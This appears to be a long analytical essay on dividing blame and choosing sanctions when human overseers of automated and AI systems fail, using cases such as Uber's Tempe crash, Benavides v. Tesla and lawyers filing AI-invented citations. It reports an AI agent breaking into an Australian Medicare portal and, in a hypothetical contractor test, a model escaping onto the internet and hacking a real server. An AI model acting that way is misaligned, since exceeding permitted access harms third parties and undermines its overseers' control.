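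*Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, 2013) examined whether different raters agreed when using HFACS and whether the same rater was consistent. HFACS is a related scheme that sorts the human causes of accidents. It does not classify blame, so good agreement on it would not show that managers agree about who is reckless.

An organisation can test its own investigators on old cases, but it should not rely on the percentage of cases on which they agree. Suppose two investigators each classify 100 acts, and each finds 90 of them blameless, in line with Reason's estimate. They agree that 85 are blameless and five are blameworthy, and disagree about the other ten. Their agreement is 90%, but they would have agreed about 82% of the time if each had picked 90 blameless acts at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for chance agreement,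 is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Of the 15 acts that at least one investigator found blameworthy, both found only five blameworthy.

Two investigators should therefore classify each serious case separately and record their answer to every question. If they reach different classes, they can find the question they answered differently, which will often concern a fact they can check, such as whether the overseer had ever seen the rule. If they still disagree after checking, the less serious class is safer, because a wrong finding of recklessness harms the overseer more than a wrong finding of carelessness harms the organisation. The exception is when leaving the overseer in the role would put others in danger, though the organisation can deal with that danger without calling her reckless.

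### The same lapse with a different result

Two reviewers at different companies approve the same destructive command without reading it. The first company has a backup and loses nothing, while the second loses a year of records. Both reviewers made the same choice, but outcome bias makes people likely to blame the second reviewer more. Philosophers use the term moral luck for this problem, in which people receive praise or blame for things partly beyond their control.

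Marx describes a Texas hospital that let luck affect how it punished nurses for medication errors. A nurse received up to 17 points for each error, based on the type of error, how the drug was given and the class of drug. The hospital then added five points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed for gross negligence. A single harmless error could therefore lead to a written warning at most, while any error followed by the patient's death could lead to dismissal. As Marx points out, an intoxicated nurse whose patient was unharmed could score far lower than a sober, well-meaning one whose patient died.

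One argument for taking results into account is that criminal law does so. A drunk driver who kills someone faces a heavier sentence than one who hits a fence. The people who lost their records may also feel that treating both reviewers alike ignores what happened to them. Marx accepts that punishment should rise with the harm when someone decided to cause it. For everyone else, he thinks discipline should depend on the risk the person chose to take, because that is the only part they controlled.

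The harm can still affect what happens next, even though it doesn't change how the conduct is classified. Baum and colleagues argue that someone who sets the limits within which an AI agent acts owes an explanation of the agent's actions even if she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. An organisation could take a similar view of its overseers. Both reviewers would receive the same coaching, but the second might also have to help explain to customers what went wrong.

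Luck also affects which lapses are classified. If the organisation investigates only lapses that cause harm, it will never classify a reviewer's lapse that happened to cause none, however fair its method. To reduce this effect, it can check a random sample of approvals and classify any lapses it finds in the same way.

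## Dividing responsibility among overseer, managers and companies

Even a fair classification of the overseer's conduct leaves out everyone else who contributed to the incident. Ruth approved a wrong proposal in the benefits office, but her manager had closed the payslip database, and the developer had sold the city a system that misread payslips. If the city investigates only Ruth, it will miss what her manager and the developer did.

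### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the operator of a complex automated system can protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the moral and legal blame despite having limited control over what happened, and the technology keeps its reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which she accepts made the accident much worse. But they had to infer the reactor's water level from another tank, which stayed full throughout. A worker had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room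 showed it. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Early headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission later described the systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

Not every accident produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error indicating that it hadn't. Patients' lawsuits targeted the manufacturer, and a New York Times headline attributed the error to a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. The technicians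 also could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators knew that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it, and the press wanted an explanation within days.

Elish draws on a handful of famous accidents and their press coverage, and she says she is studying public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her cases show that moral crumple zones form, but not how often. Her comparison suggests that employers could take the precaution of saying nothing publicly about an overseer's error until someone has examined the system the overseer was using.

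### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that government rules create the same problem in advance. He examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to the algorithm too readily, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse.

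If Green is right, rules that require human oversight do two kinds of damage. An agency can adopt an algorithm that it would not trust alone, because a human has the final say. When the algorithm then harms someone, agency leaders and vendors can blame the human who made the final decision. Green thinks this lets them claim the algorithm's benefits while avoiding responsibility for its flaws. Austria's employment service, for example, praises its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but calls it only a "second opinion" when critics point out its limitations.

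Green's clearest example of misplaced blame is from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The three technology companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. So did the police chief, who called the investigation "sloppy" and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief and the vendors had put the system into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

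That figure also strengthens the case against the officers, because a detective who knows that nearly every match is wrong has a strong reason to find other evidence before arresting anyone. Green concludes that the chief and the vendors "are the ones who should be held accountable", but the facts allow for holding the detective accountable too. He also claims that even effective human oversight would make institutions less accountable. That would happen only if investigators looked no further than the overseer, and he gives examples of this but no count of who was punished after algorithmic errors.

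His proposed remedy is useful whichever side of that argument is right. Before an agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then win public approval. A private company deploying an algorithm could at least keep a written justification of this kind. If an overseer later misses an error, investigators can check who decided that the planned oversight was enough, and on what evidence.

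### When the overseer should answer for the harm

The crumple zone theory concerns misplaced blame, so it doesn't excuse an overseer who had real control and neglected to use it. Elish calls it "of course reasonable" to hold humans accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. She complains that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

Overseers who are never held accountable are also poor safeguards. Managers cannot watch every approval, so the office depends on overseers doing checks that nobody sees. If Colin skips his checks and the office blames only his quota, colleagues who did theirs under the same quota may wonder why they bothered. If a flaw in the surrounding system were enough to excuse overseers, it would also excuse their managers, who have budgets, deadlines and superiors of their own.

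It can be hard to judge what counts as real control, as Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 shows. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, which left the pilots in control without some of the usual automatic protections. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Lowering the nose would have saved it, and Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to do so.

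So the pilots formally had the power to prevent the crash, but the two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. At the steepest angles the computer rejected its readings and the stall warning stopped, so whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. An investigator who asked only whether the pilots had a working control stick would miss these facts.

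### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down just before the impact. Police said she had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a newspaper that Uber "would likely not be at fault".

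The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked beyond the operator. Its preliminary report, which Elish summarises, described software that failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. In November 2019, the board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. But it also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to keep them from becoming complacent, and it traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. It added that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient, and that Herzberg had been impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk.

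The consequences were less evenly spread:

| | The operator | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigators | Her distraction was the probable cause | Its poor safety practices contributed |
| Criminal law | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation | A county prosecutor announced in 2019 that she had found no basis for criminal liability |
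| Civil law | No jury assessed her share of the fault | It settled with the victim's family |

The NTSB looks for causes to prevent other accidents and does not decide legal liability, so its criticism of Uber does not show that the prosecutor was wrong. Still, the operator was the only person a court punished for the death, although the board found that her employer's practices had contributed to it. Because Uber settled, no jury decided what percentage of the fault was the company's.

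Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, calls the operator a "liability sponge". On this view, the job led her to stream a television programme, because people who passively watch a reliable system lose vigilance and look for stimulation. This explains why her mind might have wandered better than it explains why she streamed a programme. Uber banned its operators from using phones while driving, and she could have obeyed the rule. On James Reason's decision tree, breaking a rule she could have obeyed points towards a "possible reckless violation".

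The monotony does count against Uber, though. Uber had recently cut the operators in each car from two to one, although the hazards of passive monitoring were well known. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage. Vasquez had the power to prevent the death, so she was not simply a crumple zone. The police chief's early remark came closer to making her one, since it suggested that her conduct settled the question of Uber's conduct.

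### Benavides v. Tesla

A Miami jury had to divide fault explicitly in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

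Tesla usually defends such cases by blaming the driver, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This defence had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had not chosen to use Autopilot, so they were not responsible for any fault of McGee's.

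The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it did not prevent drivers from using Autopilot on roads like this one, use a camera to check that they were paying attention, or brake for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The jury awarded $59 million in compensation to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo, and Tesla owes 33% of those amounts. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

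| | Full award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Tesla therefore had a third of the fault but owed about 74% of the damages. Compensatory damages divide a loss among those who caused it, but punitive damages punish one party's own conduct, and the jury could award them only on "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard than ordinary civil claims require. Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs and that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

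Even if the verdict stands, the final sum is in dispute. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Tesla and the plaintiffs agreed before the trial to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla says the limit is based on its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its total to about $172 million ($170.3 million on the unrounded figures). The plaintiffs say it is based on the whole $129 million, which would put the limit at $387 million and leave the award unchanged.

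#### The case for blaming only the driver

In its motion to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. Business groups supporting Tesla develop this argument in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They say that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. They add that the three missing features were not standard at the time, and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge available when the company made it. They also warn that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may brake for hazards that don't exist and cause a collision with the car behind.

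The warning about phantom braking is a fair reason for leaving out one of the three features, but it is irrelevant to where drivers can use Autopilot. The argument about the accelerator is stronger, because a driver who overrides a system normally takes back responsibility for what the car does. The plaintiffs answer that McGee was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). If he thought the car would stop by itself, the design may have contributed to his decision to look for the phone.

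Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so the court could still overturn the 67/33 split.

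A deployer should be careful about borrowing those percentages. McGee was a customer driving his own car, whereas the Uber operator was an employee doing a job her employer had designed. An employer chooses the overseer's hours, tools and workload, so it would usually bear more responsibility than a manufacturer whose customer misused the product.

### How outsiders assign blame

Experiments suggest that people judging an accident from outside tend to blame the human more than the machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read short accounts of crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. This bias would matter in cases like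 Tempe and Key Largo, where the human and the technology arguably failed together.

A system's advice can also increase the blame placed on its overseer. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than a thousand American adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about half sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the problem, compared with nearly three quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Participants tended to blame the radiologist less when they were given the AI's error rates.

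It is reasonable to judge a radiologist who ignored a correct warning more harshly than one who received no warning, because the warning gave her more information. How much more harshly depends on how often such warnings are wrong, so investigators who tell a panel that the overseer disagreed with the AI should also report the system's false-alarm rate.

The participants were online volunteers who read short descriptions, without lawyers, witnesses or discussion with other jurors. But managers also often judge an incident from a short description, and overseers who expect this have another reason not to override the AI. Htin describes social workers who use predictive algorithms as facing blame for ignoring the data if they override the system and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they don't override it.

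### Incidents that involve more than one organisation

When an incident involves more than one organisation, it helps to ask separately who set up the system, who was watching it and who told the people affected. In June 2026, during research by OpenAI, one of the company's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August but did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September.

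OpenAI was responsible for both the research and the notification, but different employees may have been responsible for each. Letting the agent reach the internet and letting a month pass before sending an email were separate decisions. An investigator could find that the break-in was hard to foresee but the delay was inexcusable, and a single finding that "OpenAI was at fault" would hide that difference.

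Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, wants Australia to prosecute the company and hold its officers accountable. He argues that the company could have prevented the hack by disconnecting the computer from the internet. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, points out that prosecution would be difficult because offences such as unauthorised access to restricted data generally require intention or knowledge, which an AI agent cannot legally have. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the necessary state of mind, even though they had not directed or foreseen what it did. If the prosecutor cannot prove this, nobody is guilty of the offence, although several people may have been careless. The organisations then have to establish for themselves who was careless, because a criminal court may never do so.

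#### Tests run by a contractor

Responsibility is harder to divide if an outside firm runs the tests. In a hypothetical case, a developer hires a contractor to find out how well its new model can hack into computers. The contractor builds a closed network of practice targets but leaves a route to the internet open by mistake. Beth, an overseer at the developer, watches the logs. At 2 a.m. she sees the model connecting to an address that isn't on her list of targets. She messages the contractor, whose engineer replies that all the addresses are simulated. She lets the test continue, and the model breaks into a real company's server. The developer and the contractor both find out the next day, but each assumes the other will tell the victim, so nobody does for two weeks.

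The contractor configured the network and its engineer gave a false assurance without checking, so it would be unfair to treat Beth as the person who let the model out. Whether she should have paused the test depends on what she knew and what she was able to do. If the developer had given her a button that suspended the model, and pausing for an hour would have caused little disruption, she could reasonably have asked the engineer to prove his claim before continuing. If the contract let only the contractor pause a test, the developer's managers had given her a job without the authority she needed to do it.

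The contract may require the contractor to pay for any damage, but it doesn't establish who could have prevented the incident, and neither company can discipline the other's employees. Both should therefore investigate, share their logs and agree on a single timeline. Otherwise the developer will blame the contractor for misconfiguring the network, and the contractor will blame the developer for failing to monitor its model, when both failures occurred.

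Responsibility is easier to divide before the test. The contract should name the person who checks for a route to the internet before each run, and the people at each company who can stop the run without the other company's consent. It should also name the person who notifies any victim and set a deadline for doing so. If that person misses the deadline, the other company should have to send the notice.

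### Listing the decisions

Investigators can deal with all of these cases by listing decisions before discussing who is to blame. For each decision that contributed to the incident, they write down who made it, who else could have changed it, and what the downsides of a different choice would have been. The list includes decisions to leave things unchanged, such as keeping a quota after reviewers complained about it.

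The cost matters because almost any accident looks preventable if money and time are no object. Htin uses a formula from American negligence law, named after the judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they omit a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so *P* should be the reduction in probability that the precaution would have achieved. Suppose reviewing samples of cabin footage would cost a test-car company $150,000 a year and cut the annual chance of a fatal crash from 3% to 1%. If the company values preventing a death at $10 million, the review is worth 0.02 × $10 million, or $200,000 a year, so skipping it is negligent. A second operator in every car might cost $4 million a year and cut the chance from 3% to 0.5%. That reduction is worth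 only $250,000 a year, so by this formula the company could refuse to add second operators without being negligent.

A pedestrian might object that she bears the risk of the tests while the company gets the benefit. The formula also relies on estimates that the company would supply. It is more useful for comparing precautions than as a defence. A company that rejects the expensive precaution has more reason to take the cheap one, and it could also run fewer cars.

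The formula can also show that a duty was impossible. Htin's example is a hospital that buys an AI system because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see. The doctor can't verify those patterns, so her *B* is effectively infinite. Htin would put more of the burden on developers, on the principle that liability belongs with whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. After an unexplained harm, Htin would presume negligence unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised risk standard. That would help victims who cannot see inside the system. But a developer could have complete paperwork and still have shipped a bad product, and looking for the one party with the lowest cost can distract from another that could also have prevented the harm at little cost.

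#### The method applied to Tempe

The costs below are rough judgments of what each alternative would have involved.

| Decision | Who made it | Who else could have changed it | Cost of choosing differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a phone during the drive | The operator | Managers, if they had spotted the habit earlier | Boredom |
| Rarely reviewing the cabin footage | Managers supervising the operators | Senior managers | Some staff time each week |
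| Putting one operator in each car instead of two | Managers of the test programme | Uber's executives | A second wage for every car |
| Switching off the Volvo's emergency braking | Engineers | Managers who approved the cars for public roads | Engineering work to stop the two systems interfering with each other, and possibly some needless braking |
| Testing software that could not reliably identify a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Engineers and test managers | Executives who set the schedule | Slower development, or testing on simpler roads |
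| Allowing tests with little supervision | Arizona officials | State lawmakers | Inspectors, and perhaps fewer companies testing in the state |

The first two rows show two of the easiest changes, one for the operator and one for her managers. The operator could have put her phone away, and her managers could have caught the habit by looking at footage they already had. Blaming the operator does not excuse the managers, because it was part of their job to expect that some operators would get bored and pick up a phone.

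#### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

Investigators might try to turn the table into percentages by estimating how likely each change was to prevent the death by itself. Suppose they estimate 90% for an attentive operator, 70% for the Volvo's braking, 50% for a second operator and 40% for regular footage reviews. These figures add up to 250% because several of the changes would each probably have been enough, and the fact that one person could have prevented the death doesn't mean that others couldn't have.

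The total can also be too low. Suppose an AI agent may delete a database if either of two reviewers approves, and both approve without reading the request. If one had refused, the other's approval would still have allowed the deletion, so both reviewers score zero. Both were careless, and it would be absurd to let them off for that reason. The NESS test avoids this mistake by counting both reviewers as causes, since either approval was enough without the other.

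A jury's percentages have to add up to 100 because the jury is dividing a fixed loss, and a plaintiff shouldn't be compensated twice for the same loss. Discipline and repair have no fixed total. Uber could have sanctioned both the operator for using her phone and a manager for never checking, without reducing either sanction. It could also have restored the emergency braking without deciding whether anyone deserved blame for turning it off. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that accidents can happen when every component works as specified, so some rows of a table like this may lead to a repair but no sanction.

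The list of decisions that contributed to an incident needs a limit, and a sensible one is to leave out any decision whose maker could not reasonably have foreseen the danger or changed course. A manager who writes the list could start it on the day of the incident and so leave out her own earlier decisions, such as setting a quota. Managers whose decisions might appear on the list should therefore not choose where it starts, and the overseer should be able to propose additions. If the investigators reject one, they should give their reason in the report.

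## Choosing and escalating a sanction

After investigators have listed the decisions behind an incident and classified the overseer's conduct, the organisation may have to choose a penalty for her, unless her error was honest. It then has to decide how severe the penalty should be and what the penalty for a repeat would be.

### Why penalties start small

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations, including some in Switzerland, Japan and Spain. In the arrangements that lasted, a first offence usually brought a small penalty, even when the offender could have gained far more by cheating. Ostrom thought that a small fine worked mainly as information. The offender learned that somebody was watching, and everyone else learned that they weren't fools for obeying the rules. A farmer who took water out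 of turn in a drought could pay the fine and stay on good terms with the neighbours, and the community kept its heavy penalties for people who continued to break the rules.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a similar idea into a theory of government regulation in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which presents enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade a company to comply. The levels above are a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally its revocation. The regulator moves up when the company resists and back down when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works better if the company knows the regulator is able and willing to go as far as revoking its licence.

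There is a good argument for starting with mild sanctions for overseers. A reviewer might skip a check once because she is careless, because nobody explained it to her, or because she was having a terrible week. A mild response does little harm if one of the more charitable explanations is right. If she skips the check again after a clear warning, those explanations become less likely and a heavier penalty is easier to justify.

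Escalation is harder to justify purely as a deterrent. If every skipped check risks the same harm and is equally likely to be discovered, a penalty that deters the tenth should also deter the first, so a lighter first penalty only weakens deterrence. The case for escalation therefore depends on how much the organisation learns from a repeat offence.

Small fines can increase the behaviour they are meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. After six centres introduced a small fine, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high when the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. A reviewer who loses $20 for each unopened payslip might see the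 penalty the same way, so a fine is a poor choice for the lowest step.

Evidence on quick, predictable penalties is mixed. Under HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, every missed appointment or failed drug test led to a short jail stay. In a randomised trial, its participants were much less likely than others on probation to be arrested again. A later trial at four sites on the US mainland, with more than 1,500 people, found no such benefit overall. People on probation differ greatly from office workers who approve an AI system's proposals, and neither trial compared rising penalties with flat ones.

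Robert Baldwin and Julia Black object in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating sanctions one step at a time can be wrong when the risk is catastrophic. An overseer who deliberately disables the monitoring of a dangerous system shouldn't get just an informal warning because it was her first offense. Every system of graduated sanctions in current use has some way of skipping steps.

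### Ladders that organisations use now

#### Workplace warnings

Many American employers use progressive discipline, which runs from a spoken warning to a written warning, a suspension and then dismissal. The practice comes mostly from company policy or union contracts.

In Great Britain, the public body Acas publishes a code of practice that employment tribunals take into account. Under the code, misconduct normally leads to a written warning. Further misconduct within a set period normally leads to a final written warning, after which the employee risks dismissal. An employer can go straight to a final warning if the first act was serious enough, and can dismiss for a single act of gross misconduct, though only after a fair procedure. Each warning should state what the employee did wrong, what has to change and how long it will stay current. Acas's guidance suggests six months for a first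 written warning and twelve for a final one.

#### Nuclear fitness for duty

US nuclear plants have graduated sanctions with set minimum periods, but only for alcohol and drug violations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 26.75 Sanctions* sets these minimums, which the company running the plant can exceed. A worker loses authorization for at least 14 days after a first confirmed positive drug or alcohol test, and for at least five years after a later one. Anyone who uses or sells illegal drugs or drinks alcohol in the plant's protected area loses authorization for at least five years, even for a first violation. Any further violation after a five-year denial leads to permanent denial.

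A worker who tampers with a test is permanently excluded on the first offense. A worker who resigns before the company acts on a first positive test is excluded for five years, while one who stays is excluded for at least 14 days.

The regulator chose a different scale for plants licensed under Part 53, a newer route. *10 C.F.R. § 26.610* sets minimum denials of 14 days for a first positive test, three years for a second, and five years for drugs or alcohol on site. Denial is permanent for a third positive test or for trying to subvert a test. The minimum for a second positive test is three years on this scale and five on the other, which suggests that the exact numbers rest on judgment.

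Copying these periods for oversight errors would be a mistake. Workers can choose not to drink before a shift, and a laboratory can confirm whether they drank, but even a careful overseer can miss a bad output, and whether a particular miss was careless is usually open to argument. The nuclear ladder is a better model for conduct that an overseer fully controls, such as forging a colleague's initials.

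Its treatment of unconfirmed results is worth copying, though. A company may temporarily remove a worker after an initial positive test for marijuana or cocaine only if the laboratory confirmed at least 85% of such results for that drug in the past year. The worker keeps full pay and benefits. If the result turns out to be negative, the company must erase anything that could link the worker to the removal and confirm in writing that it won't disclose the removal. An AI deployer could use the same terms when it takes an overseer off the approval queue during an investigation.

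#### The Federal Aviation Administration

The FAA has more discretion. Its enforcement order (FAA, 2007) listed remedies ranging from education and remedial training to legal action. The FAA has amended the current version, Order 2150.3C, 13 times. According to the FAA, staff choose among compliance action, administrative action and legal enforcement. Compliance action means working with the pilot to fix the problem, for instance through training, and administrative action means a formal letter that carries no suspension or fine.

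AOPA's *Enforcement Actions*, a guide from a US pilots' association, explains that the FAA doesn't use the compliance route when a violation poses an unacceptable risk to safety. The guide says the pilot should then expect legal enforcement, with her certificate suspended or revoked depending partly on how severe the FAA rates the violation. Cooperation can reduce the penalty, according to the National Law Review. The FAA therefore grades a case by risk and by how the pilot responds, and it can suspend her certificate without going through the lower steps first.

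#### The Douglas factors

US federal agencies use a list of considerations in place of a fixed ladder. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, drew up twelve of them in a 1981 case, *Douglas v. Veterans Administration*, after summarising earlier rulings on whether penalties were reasonable. MSPB's *Determining the Penalty* confirms that they remain in use and that the Board can review an agency's choice of penalty against them. The agency may choose a reprimand, a suspension, a demotion or removal, and it has to weigh:

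- the nature and seriousness of the offence, and whether it was intentional, inadvertent or frequently repeated;
- the employee's job level, disciplinary record, length of service and performance;
- the effect on her ability to do the job and on her supervisors' confidence in her;
- the penalties other employees received for similar conduct, and any table of penalties the agency has published;
- how notorious the offence was and what it did to the agency's reputation;
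- how clearly the agency had told her about the rule;
- her potential for rehabilitation, and mitigating circumstances such as unusual job tensions;
- whether a lesser sanction would be enough to deter her and others.

*The Douglas Factors*, from the U.S. Office of Personnel Management, lists seriousness and intent first among twelve factors for choosing a penalty. The federal employees' union AFGE notes that not all twelve apply in every case.

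Suppose Colin, the reviewer who approved forty proposals without opening a payslip, worked for a federal agency. The clear written instruction would count against him. In his favour, half his team did the same, and if the agency has never disciplined any of them, a suspension for Colin alone would be hard to defend. An impossible quota could count as an unusual job tension. But the factors have no weights, so two fair-minded managers could still choose different penalties. The notoriety factor is also a problem, because a lapse becomes notorious largely through its consequences, which depend partly on luck, and classifying lapses by conduct is meant to exclude luck.

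| Ladder | Steps | What triggers a higher step | What can lower the penalty | How long an earlier lapse counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acas code, Great Britain | Written warning, final written warning, dismissal | Misconduct while a warning is current, or one serious act | The employee's explanation and record | As stated in the warning, often six or twelve months |
| Nuclear fitness for duty, § 26.75 | 14 days, five years, permanent | Another confirmed positive test, use on site, or tampering | Nothing reduces the minimum | No time limit |
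| FAA | Compliance action, administrative action, legal enforcement | Unacceptable risk, greater severity | Cooperation | A violation found in the past five years rules out the waiver for people who report to NASA |
| US federal staff | Reprimand, suspension, demotion, removal | The twelve factors together | The same factors, including job tensions | No fixed period |

An expiry date on warnings matters more for overseers than for most staff. Someone who reviews thousands of outputs a year will eventually have another lapse, and if warnings never expired, that lapse could get her dismissed however old her earlier warning was.

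### Lawyers who signed invented citations

A lawyer who files a brief drafted by an AI system is a signatory. Language models sometimes invent the court decisions they cite, and judges have now punished enough lawyers for filing these citations that we can see how the penalties have changed.

Courts first responded to AI-invented citations with fines. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. The lawyers had filed decisions invented by ChatGPT and stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed.

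In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the Northern District of Alabama deliberately broke with this approach. A partner at the law firm Butler Snow asked ChatGPT for supporting cases and put five false citations into two motions without checking them. A colleague corrected the grammar, signed the motions and filed them. The head of their practice group allowed his name on both, and did not routinely check citations or ask anyone else to. Judge Anna Manasco called modest fines "insufficient deterrents". She publicly reprimanded all three men, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar. The firm had commissioned an independent review of their other filings, and she decided not to suspend them after seeing the results.

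The judge considered each person's part separately. She released two other lawyers whose names appeared on the motions but who had not worked on them. She also released the firm, Butler Snow, which had warned its lawyers about invented citations in 2023 and required written permission and full checks for any use of AI tools. Releasing the firm seems a little generous. Butler Snow admitted at the hearing that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify a filing even when a senior lawyer sends it to them, and that lack of clarity let the false citations reach the court. The practice group's ordinary workflow also included no check.

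The corrected motions showed that real cases supported the same legal points. The firm asked the judge to take this into account, but she refused, calling it "a stroke of pure luck". She thought a lighter sanction would encourage lawyers who were already sure of their conclusions to let an AI system find support for them.

Her argument that fines don't deter lawyers is weaker. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail*, a commentary on the case, cites a running count of at least 144 such incidents in the United States and 234 worldwide. But lawyers were also using AI much more, and nobody knows how many briefs they drafted with it, so the count could rise even if fines were deterring people. The same reasoning would imply that her own sanctions failed, since lawyers kept filing invented citations after *Johnson v. Dunn*.

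Increasing a person's penalty because others were not deterred also raises a question of fairness, since a graduated scheme bases increases on that person's own past conduct. Judge Manasco raised the penalty for three lawyers partly because fines had failed to deter others. She could defend this by pointing to repeated public warnings from courts and to the firm's own warnings. An employer that wants to raise the starting penalty for a kind of lapse needs to give a similar warning first and apply the new penalty only to later conduct.

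#### The suspensions of 2026

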